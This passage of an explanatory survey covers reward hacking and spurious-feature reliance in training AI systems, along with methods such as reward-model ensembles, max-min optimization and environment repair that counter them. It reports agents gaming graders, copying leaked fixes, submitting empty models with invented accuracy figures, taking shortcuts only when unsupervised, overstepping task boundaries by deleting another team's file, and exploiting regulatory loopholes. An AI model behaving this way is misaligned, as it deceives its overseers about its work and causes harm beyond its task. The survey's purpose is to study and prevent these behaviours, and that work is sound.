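| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the background alone, group DRO made the model less dependent on the background but more than twice as sensitive to the object. Like the watermark in the earlier waterbird example, the object predicted the car well in every group, matching it in about 95% of the images.

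Li and colleagues tested three other methods that use labels. In all of them, the unlabelled feature reduced accuracy 1.2 to 3.9 times as much as it did with ordinary training. The highest figure came from discarding images until all groups were the same size, when only the object was labelled.

Just Train Twice, which infers the important examples from a first model's mistakes, has the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, the two figures were nearly equal. The first model's mistakes therefore reflect different features depending on when its training stops, and the second model learns to avoid one feature at the expense of the other.

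Li and colleagues also found an incidental feature that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the validation images of cartons has one. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The watermark also affected CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, probably because carton photographs there have watermarks too.

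Here too, reducing a network's reliance on one feature could increase its reliance on another. Training on images redrawn in different artistic styles made a network less dependent on texture. But adding a watermark to carton images then raised its accuracy on them by 36 points, compared with 30 points after ordinary training.

The methods that clearly avoided the problem relied on knowledge of both features. In UrbanCars, none of the four methods that use labels increased reliance on either feature when given labels for both. The researchers' own method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to list the kinds of features to vary. It alters each kind separately, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights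 the final layers accordingly. Two general-purpose methods also avoided increasing reliance on either feature in UrbanCars, but one helped only slightly and the other helped mainly with the object. On ImageNet, both increased reliance on at least one feature.

Later methods have made uneven progress. *MiMu* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to work without a list of features. It hides random parts of the input from the model's attention, so that the model can't depend on one region, and penalizes confident mistakes. On photographs with random backgrounds and another class's watermark, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%, while none of nine earlier methods changed it by more than 0.6 points. On a language test where the model judges whether two similarly worded questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% for pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8%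 for pairs with the same meaning.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares methods that correct a model after training. When both features in UrbanCars were unusual, CLIP got every image in its worst group wrong. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 0% with one correction, but rose to 1.6% with another and to 58.1% with a third, FairerCLIP.

### Why removing one feature can hurt

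Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each feature provides evidence for one of two labels. If a feature is right with probability $p$ in training, the strength of its evidence is

$$s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Designers can remove an incidental feature's influence by randomizing it in every training example. The classifier then adds up the evidence from the remaining features, and it is correct when

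$$s_{\text{reliable}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j>0,$$

where the sums cover the incidental features that training has not randomized.

Suppose the reliable feature is right 80% of the time, the background 90% and a watermark 85%. Their strengths are about 1.4, 2.2 and 1.7. The next table gives the total evidence for the correct label when the reliable feature is right.

| Randomized in training | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
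|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | −2.5 |
| Watermark | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Background | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Randomizing the watermark makes the classifier fail when only the background misleads, because the watermark had been offsetting the background. But the worst-case total improves from −2.5 to −0.8. Alavi proved that in this model, randomizing more features never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it may lower accuracy in particular groups. Worst-group accuracy reaches 100% once the reliable feature outweighs all the remaining incidental features, so designers don't always have to find every incidental feature.

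The UrbanCars results follow the same pattern. Group DRO with labels for one feature did worse than ordinary training when only the other feature was unusual, but better when both were. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have missed the new weakness.

Alavi also tested the theory on photographs of birds with two incidental features, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test, a network had to distinguish cats from dogs in images with eight artificial features, such as coloured borders. After training that randomized four of them, accuracy was 42.4 points lower on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

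The eight features were also hard to detect one at a time. Changing a single feature rarely changed the network's answer, because the others still pointed to the same label. A test based on changed answers detected no incidental features in three of five training runs. A more sensitive test, based on changes in the network's confidence, detected all eight. So if an exploit has several alternative cues and removing one doesn't change the policy's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the policy does not use that cue.

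Automatic image editors could supply more variation, but they sometimes change the object the model is supposed to recognize. Alavi simulated this error by replacing the bird in 5% of the edited images while keeping the old label. When training randomized only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Training that randomized both features tolerated more such errors.

### The minimum over several reward models

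Designers can also vary the reward. Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The answers improve at first, but with enough optimization the score often keeps rising while their quality falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and gave each answer $a$ to a question $q$ the lowest of their scores:

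$$R_{\min}(q,a)=\min_i R_i(q,a)$$

The minimum score is too high only if every model's score is too high. If four models wrongly give an answer 8 but the fifth gives it 3, its reward is 3, whereas the average would be 7.

The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate human disagreement. One experiment picked the highest-scoring answer from up to 12,500 candidates. With the minimum, quality never declined as the number of candidates grew, whereas with the average it eventually did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it unless the researchers added a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and a penalty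 that large noticeably lowered quality.

All five reward models in Coste and colleagues' experiments learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. A consistent bias in the labels would therefore affect all five. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) examined such shared errors. According to the summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), it found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because some failures are common to every model. Combining them helps more if the models already differ before they learn from preferences.

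Afrin and Shihab make the limit exact for averages. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$\text{quality}+c+u_j,$$

where $c$ is an error that all judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. These errors vary from answer to answer, average to zero and are independent of one another. With $J$ judges whose own errors have equal variance, the error of the average score has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

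If the shared error $c$ has a variance of 1 and each judge's own error has a variance of 4, the error in the average score has a variance of 5 with one judge, 1.8 with five judges, and never less than 1. Taking the minimum score doesn't remove $c$ either, because $c$ raises or lowers every score equally.

Disagreement between the judges depends only on their individual errors, so it doesn't reveal $c$. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared error. A good answer and one that fools every judge equally can have the same scores, so some outside measure of quality is necessary. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

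More judges can still be useful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a stand-in reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's answers, and uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking. But averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using other models' judgements instead of known answers. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had apparently found ways of answering that fooled all the evaluators.

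### Every reward with a given correlation

Taking the worst case over a few reward models protects only against mistakes that the models don't all share. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead takes the worst case over every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy reward.

They measure this correlation on the behaviour of a *reference policy*, an existing policy such as a language model before further training. Let $\hat R$ be the stand-in reward, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. If the true reward $R$ has the same scale, the uncertainty set is

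$$\mathcal R=\Big\{R:\ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R\hat R]=r\Big\}.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst reward in this set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_\pi[R]$$

The inner minimum has an exact solution, because every reward in the set has the form

$$R=r\hat R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W.$$

Here $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the stand-in reward under the reference policy. The adversary can otherwise choose $W$ freely, and it makes $W$ low for whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. To measure this change in behaviour, let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Then

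$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

If $g=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]$ is the new policy's gain on the stand-in reward, its worst-case return is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The first term rewards the policy for its gain. The second penalizes changes in behaviour that the stand-in reward doesn't account for.

Suppose $r=0.6$. A policy with a gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.25 has a worst-case return of $0.6-0.8\times0.5=0.2$. Another policy has a gain of 3 but behaves very differently from the reference policy, with a $\chi^2$ of 34, so its worst-case return is $1.8-0.8\times5=-2.2$. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so the first policy is certain to improve on it if the true reward is in the set and the first policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. The second policy might do much worse.

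This approach extends earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking as a case where optimizing such a correlated reward leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. Their method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), also penalizes departures from the reference policy. On the same scale, ORPO maximizes

$$g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The max-min method doesn't penalize the part of the change that the stand-in reward explains. Its penalty also becomes much heavier relative to the gain when the correlation is low. At $r=0.3$, the penalty's relative weight is about 3.2, compared with 0.95 for ORPO.

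### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested both methods in five environments with known flaws in the stand-in reward:

- **Traffic:** the reward counts vehicle speed instead of commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the reward leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose:** the reward measures the patient's expected costs instead of blood sugar control.
- **Tomato:** watering tomatoes earns reward, but so does being at a sprinkler.
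- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

The true returns in the table are in each environment's own units. The worst-case returns use the scale on which the reference policy scores 0.

| Environment | Reference, true return | ORPO, true return | Max-min, true return | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
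| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true return in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but ORPO had a higher true return in three of them. In the pandemic environment, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The max-min method avoided this. In the language-model environment, a group of reward models reached 16.1, barely above the reference policy.

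Every worst-case figure for the max-min method is negative. Keeping the reference policy would have scored 0, so training did not find the best policy by the method's own standard. The guarantee of improvement also doesn't apply to these trained policies, although they all improved on the reference policy under the true reward.

A variant of the method restricts the adversary to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between vehicles. Its worst-case returns were 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic one. But recalculating the worst case with the true reward's features, some of which had been missing in training, lowered these figures to −0.12 and −0.17. As with the unlabelled object in UrbanCars, the protection didn't extend to features outside the set.

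The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation $r$, which designers don't usually know. In the traffic environment, the max-min method had a true return of −750 with $r$ set to 0.3. The return fell to −1,428 with $r$ at 0.1 and −1,337 with $r$ at 0.9, both much worse than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose $r$ by worst-case return, while ORPO's setting was chosen using the true reward, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. They suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of cases with known true rewards, or minimizing the largest regret over possible values of $r$.

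### States the reference policy never visits

The correlation does not limit the true reward in states that the reference policy never visits, or for actions it never takes. The adversary can make the reward in these cases arbitrarily low, so even a small chance of encountering one can make the worst case arbitrarily bad. In theory, the policy being trained should therefore avoid them. This would block an exploit such as overwriting a test script, even if it works in every training environment, provided the reference policy never uses it.

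In practice, an algorithm has to estimate how often each policy visits each state. To do this, Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They found that ORPO's original version trained this network too little. In the traffic environment, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the network identified as new, while the max-min policy spent none. Training the network longer halved ORPO's figure. It also improved ORPO's worst-case performance in all four environments where they tried it, so better estimation accounts for part of the max-min method's advantage.

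The worst-case figures in the table leave out these new situations, which matters most in the tomato environment. ORPO with the better-trained network had a worst case of −1.09 there, better than the max-min method's −1.37, but it spent about three times as much time in new situations (0.003% compared with 0.001%). If the lowest possible reward in those situations is below about −13,500 on the same scale, the max-min method has the better worst case once they are counted. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network detected no new situations for any policy, but Liu, Sun and Zheng caution that it may have missed rare ones.

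Staying close to the reference policy can also discourage useful new strategies. The penalty depends on how unfamiliar a policy's behaviour is, and a useful strategy can be as unfamiliar as an exploit. If the reference policy never uses a better way to solve a problem, the max-min method will avoid that solution too.

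## Closing exploits in the training of language-model agents

For a language-model agent, an environment consists of a task, its files and tools, and a *grader*, the program or second model that scores the result. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a project with a bug, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. Developers control all of these parts, so when they discover an exploit they can often change the environment to block it.

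### Searching for exploits before training

Xiaomi partly automated this process when it trained its MiMo-V2.6 models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. Its report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, 68% of them coding. A common exploit was to find a published fix instead of repairing the bug. One agent, given the task of repairing an old version of pytest, a testing tool for Python, installed a newer version and read the corrected code. Other agents downloaded the current source file or looked up the change that fixed the bug. A copied fix passes the tests, so ordinary training would reinforce the copying.

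Xiaomi's procedure has five steps:

1. Clean every environment. This means removing build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might reveal the solution, deleting all later versions of the code, and blocking network access to them.
2. Let a separate "hack agent" look for ways to pass without doing the task. It tries exploits from earlier experiments and also searches for new ones.
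3. Use its findings to improve the cleaning and the access restrictions.
4. Run the hack agent again on the repaired environments, and repeat until it can't find a working exploit in any of them.
5. During training, regularly audit the policy's attempts and repair any further weaknesses.

The hack agent found many exploits that the researchers had not seen in training and had missed during cleaning. Later rounds kept exposing more, so one round of repairs would not have been enough.

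Xiaomi also checked the tests themselves. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judged the solutions. If a solution passed the tests but the auditor judged it wrong, the tests probably had a gap. Such disagreements can also reveal flaws in the scoring rule.

Another defence, used during training on many of the coding tasks, is an AI grader that compares a group of attempts. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to 0. Xiaomi trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose 6 of 16 attempts solve the task, 4 copy a fix and 6 fail. Without the grader, the average is 0.625, and copying and solving both get +0.375. If the grader catches all 4 copies, the average falls to 0.375, so copying gets −0.375 and solving gets +0.625. But if no attempt solves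 the task honestly, every reward is 0 after the grader's changes, and training discourages copying no more than honest failure.

Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training runs. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would still be 500 per step, and the figure leaves out exploits that the auditors missed. The cleaned environments also don't fully account for the low rate, because before reinforcement learning Xiaomi had trained the models on examples in which they recognized and corrected their own exploits.

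Xiaomi's audits also found subtler workarounds in policies trained without the AI grader, which increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed validation checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Such code is more likely to pass the tests even without a leaked answer. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the task. These results suggest that blocking leaks leaves other ways to satisfy a test. However, the comparison varied the grader rather than the cleaning, so it can't show that the cleaning caused the workarounds.

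Penalizing exploits has a risk that repairing environments does not. If a penalty for shortcuts also covered a model's written reasoning, for example, the model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Such a penalty would discourage writing about a shortcut, whereas varying the environment changes whether the shortcut works.

### How this differs from worst-case training

Xiaomi's hack agent chooses actions within a given environment, whereas the adversary in environment design chooses the environment. Most of the repairs happen before the policy starts training. The policy then learns from a broad mixture of tasks, with no extra weight on those where it performs worst.

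Xiaomi's training does the opposite of worst-case training in one respect: it discards any task where all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail. If a policy always tries an exploit that no longer works, it fails every time and the task drops out of training. Learnability, a score used in some environment design methods, has the same drawback. An adversary that could measure regret accurately would keep selecting such a task if it was solvable.

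If an exploit works in some environments and fails in others, worst-case training may select a policy that uses the exploit only where it works. Repairing every environment removes any gain from doing so. But a policy trained in repaired environments gets no practice at leaving a working exploit alone, and it may have network access again once people use it for real work.

The protection also depends on how well the hack agent finds exploits, much as minimax regret depends on how well the adversary finds bad levels. A policy may discover exploits during training that the hack agent missed, so Xiaomi kept auditing.

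Xiaomi deliberately varied one part of the environment, the *harness*, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it sees. It trained a model with four simple harnesses and tested it with three others. The model's average success rate with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% on a coding benchmark. Varying the harness resembles domain randomization and should discourage strategies that depend on one harness, but the test measured competence, not exploits.

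Other developers also adapt environments mainly to make agents more competent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches: adjusting the internal parameters of a simulated environment, matching task difficulty to the agent's ability, and widening the range of environments. COvolve and group DRO for mathematical reasoning are closer to worst-case training, although the group DRO method groups problems only by difficulty.

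### Measuring the effect of repairs

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. The tasks cover four kinds of work: processing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each kind has six steps, which agents can do separately or in sequence. The benchmark records which files an agent reads and changes, and a hidden grader recalculates the answers, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

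In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

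The next table shows how often nine of the models used an exploit. The hard versions have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but allow the same exploits.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
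| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. Afterwards, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits more often in all four kinds of work, by 12 to 15 percentage points. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged exploits, though other differences in the models' later training may have contributed. Thaman found differences in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those comparisons are even weaker evidence. The Anthropic one, for instance, compares an older model with a newer one.

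All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard tasks. For the models that used no exploits on the standard tasks, the individual increases are too small to be statistically reliable, but the overall pattern is clear. A training set of easy tasks could therefore hide an exploit that a policy uses when honest work becomes harder, so the environments need to vary in difficulty.

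Exploits also became much more common when agents had to complete five steps in sequence instead of four. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests this makes shortcuts more attractive.

Thaman then repaired the environments in four ways, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
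| Randomize file names or add markers that later files must carry | 5.2% |
| Check intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and check the output format strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average of about 4.6% on standard tasks, so the two tables aren't directly comparable. Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before the repairs and 82.8% after. These figures don't account for the work of making the repairs.

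If the models had switched to other exploits, the overall rate would have fallen much less. But Thaman tested finished models, with a limit of 15 minutes per task, and did not train any in the repaired environments. The results therefore show that repairs remove opportunities for exploits, but not what a policy would learn from thousands of further attempts in those environments. Thaman expects repairs to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

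### Closing one loophole after another

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when training continues while someone closes each exploit. They built 72 simulated environments based on regulations or similar rules, where an exploit is a plan that obeys the written rules but defeats their purpose. For example, an air traveller might book a cheap connecting flight and get off at the connection, their real destination.

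Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and all the rules added so far, then writes several plans.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions, simulates their effects and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a rule gets no reward. Other plans get more reward the higher they rank within their group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
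4. For every successful exploit, the system adds a written rule that forbids it.

In 32 of the environments, the researchers had removed the later amendments from a real regulation. After ten rounds, the model had found exploits corresponding to 61% of those amendments. The same model found only 43% when given the growing list of rules without further training. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

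In one environment, based on US drug patent law, the model first stacked several 30-month delays on the approval of a competing generic drug, a practice Congress had prohibited in 2003. After a new rule closed that route, the model found ways to delay competition through settlements that paid the competitor. The Supreme Court had opened such settlements to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later exploits involved reformulating old drugs, filing many lawsuits over one drug, and switching patients to a slightly different product. Bills against some of these practices have not become law.

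The researchers also ran five environments for 100 rounds:

| Environment | Exploits found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

This is good evidence that closing an exploit can redirect a policy to another one, but weaker evidence that the redirection cancels out the benefit. Exploits kept accumulating, but the best scores mostly came early, so many of the later exploits earned less. Some later plans reused an old exploit in wording that complied with the new rules, so the exploit count overstates how many different methods the model found. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five environments. The rules may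 also have blocked reasonable plans, so this doesn't show that the model had learned to respect the rules' purpose.

The experiment also differs from worst-case training in that none of its environments rewarded the intended behaviour over every exploit, whereas the mazes with moved cheese did. The score measured how well a plan served the person or company using it, and gave no credit for respecting the purpose of the regulation. The bonus for a new best score also encouraged the model to look for new exploits. One would therefore expect displacement as long as the reward itself remains flawed.

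The model's ability to find exploits also transferred to new environments. The researchers trained it only on the 32 historical regulations, then tested it on 40 environments with planted loopholes. A model trained directly on the planted loopholes had found about 52% of them, and the best model trained on the regulations found more than 15 percentage points more. If developers close exploits one by one but keep rewarding whatever still works, they may train a model that is better at finding exploits in general. But the model only wrote plans for a simulator, so the result may not apply directly to agents that use tools.

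Two other studies found displacement and transfer without further training. One of them, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), gave 22 models cybersecurity challenges with increasingly strict instructions not to cheat. The strictest prompt lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, but this displacement was far too small to cancel the reduction.

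In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record. Most agents copied cheats even when they were labelled as rejected. An audit that rejects an exploit but leaves it visible to other agents may therefore help spread it.

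### A flawed reward in small grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) test more simply what happens when the reward is wrong. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text. In some of these games, the reward the agent receives differs from a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four games, using only the visible reward.

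In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns a reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger ones reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the game, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24, only slightly more than the exploit earned, and a hidden score of 48.

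Changing the track might help here, even with the same reward rule. An agent that goes back and forth collects an arrow every second step. If every square had an arrow, an agent driving laps would collect one every step and clearly earn more. Tracks like this would be distinguishing environments, and a regret-based adversary could look for them if it could move the arrows.

In Absent Supervisor, varying the environment doesn't help, because the agent can see whether a supervisor is present. Taking the shortcut always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. A policy that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent therefore earns the highest visible reward in both situations, and neither maximin return nor minimax regret would rule it out. The 14-billion-parameter model apparently behaved roughly like this. Its hidden score was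 only about 25, but its visible reward was about 40, close to the estimated maximum, so it can't have incurred the penalty often.

The models did much better in a game called Distributional Shift, where the reward is correct and the obstacles move between training and testing. Models of all four sizes learned it. In another game, the reward was also correct, but most models learned to walk into water because ending the game quickly brought a smaller penalty than wandering around.

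Çağatan and Zhao tried to remove the exploits by crediting individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore, letting them see more of their past actions, and encouraging more random choices. None of these worked. They did not try varying the layouts so that the exploits would fail.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models still differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

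The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
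| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The low rates are therefore encouraging evidence that models' restraint can extend beyond the exact environments they were trained in. But rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

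The institute found no relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training methods explain the differences, CyberScoop reported. That explanation would fit the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. But neither the institute's rates nor Gray Swan's isolate the effect of better training environments from that of penalties, corrected examples or other parts of training.

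## Policies that recognise which environment they are in

A low cheating rate in tests is less reassuring if the model can tell a test from real work. Similarly, a policy that can tell its training environments apart, as the robot hand's policy partly could, may follow a separate rule in each one. The earlier policy that reversed the incidental feature only in environment C did this. Such a policy can have the same minimum score and regret as one that has learned the task in general, and the two may behave differently only in environments left out of training.

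### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that fail in this way on purpose. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and a set of easy multiple-choice questions. Every question began with one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical. The experiment had three steps:

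1. Write sample answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer starts with the character's name.
2. Train the model to imitate an equal mixture of the two, using 1,500 examples, until it answers as each character about half the time.
3. Train it by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Correct answers earn a reward, and the name earns nothing.

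After the third step, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A, close to the original model's 0.65, and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training on label B alone had the opposite effect. Since the questions were the same under both labels, the model must still have had the knowledge it needed but stopped using it under one of them.

Accuracy under label A rose but did not double, even though the model went from being Alice half the time to all the time. The rise was smaller because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer. When they sampled answers at random in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

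The effect also appeared in larger models and in less contrived versions of the task. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Larger model (Gemma 3 27B) | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Characters give a wrong answer instead of refusing | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
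| No labels, two different sets of questions | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| Characters reason in English or Chinese instead of giving a name | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The version without labels matters most here, because real environments rarely have labels. The model could tell the two sets of questions apart by their content and format.

### Why training selects a whole policy

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simple model, in which a system mixes several fixed policies and training changes only their weights. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the *training* tasks, so the system as a whole earns

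$$\bar R=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

The numbers $\eta_i$ are what training adjusts. If they move in the direction that raises $\bar R$ fastest, each changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

A policy gains weight when its reward is above the current average and loses weight when it is below. The researchers proved that every policy whose training reward is below the highest eventually loses all its weight. The formula doesn't include behaviour outside training, so Alice's refusals under label B carry no penalty when all the training questions have label A.

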